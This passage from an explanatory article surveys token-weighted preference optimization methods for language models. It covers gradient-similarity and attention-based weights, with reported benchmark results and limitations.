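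Dutulescu and colleagues argue that a gradient norm measures how much the output depends on a token, but the trainer needs to know what penalizing the token would do. Their method compares the change to the model's weights that would make a rejected token more probable with the change that would make preferred responses more probable. If the two changes have similar directions, penalizing the token would also make preferred responses less probable, so the method reduces the penalty. Correct arithmetic in a rejected solution therefore gets a smaller penalty than the step where the solution went wrong.

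The method raised the average to 42.0. Nearly three quarters of the net gain over DPO came from two benchmarks, one for reasoning and one for code, and the score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 33.3 to 29.8. The method gives every rejected token a weight between 0.27 and 0.73, which also weakens the overall penalty. Equal or random weights with the same average did worse, so the weaker penalty doesn't explain the gain. Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for training.

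The advantage was larger when training let the model move further from its starting point. At the most extreme setting, DPO lost almost all of its performance, while the weighted version reached its best average, 47.8.

Attention can supply the weights too. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the model which of two responses is better and weight each token by the attention it receives when the model gives its verdict. They report higher scores than earlier methods on three tests of conversational quality. But for one of their two models, seven of the ten tokens with the highest average weights were words like "Yes", "True" and "No". The model may attend to these words because they resemble a verdict rather than because they make a response good or bad. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) applies a related idea to reinforcement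 learning on mathematics problems. It uses attention to trace how information reaches the final answer and gives extra credit or blame to the tokens that information passes through.

None of these methods compares a wrong token with a foil. Tan and colleagues expect relevance propagation to provide better weights than gradient norms, but they did not train a model with the relevance-propagation weights.
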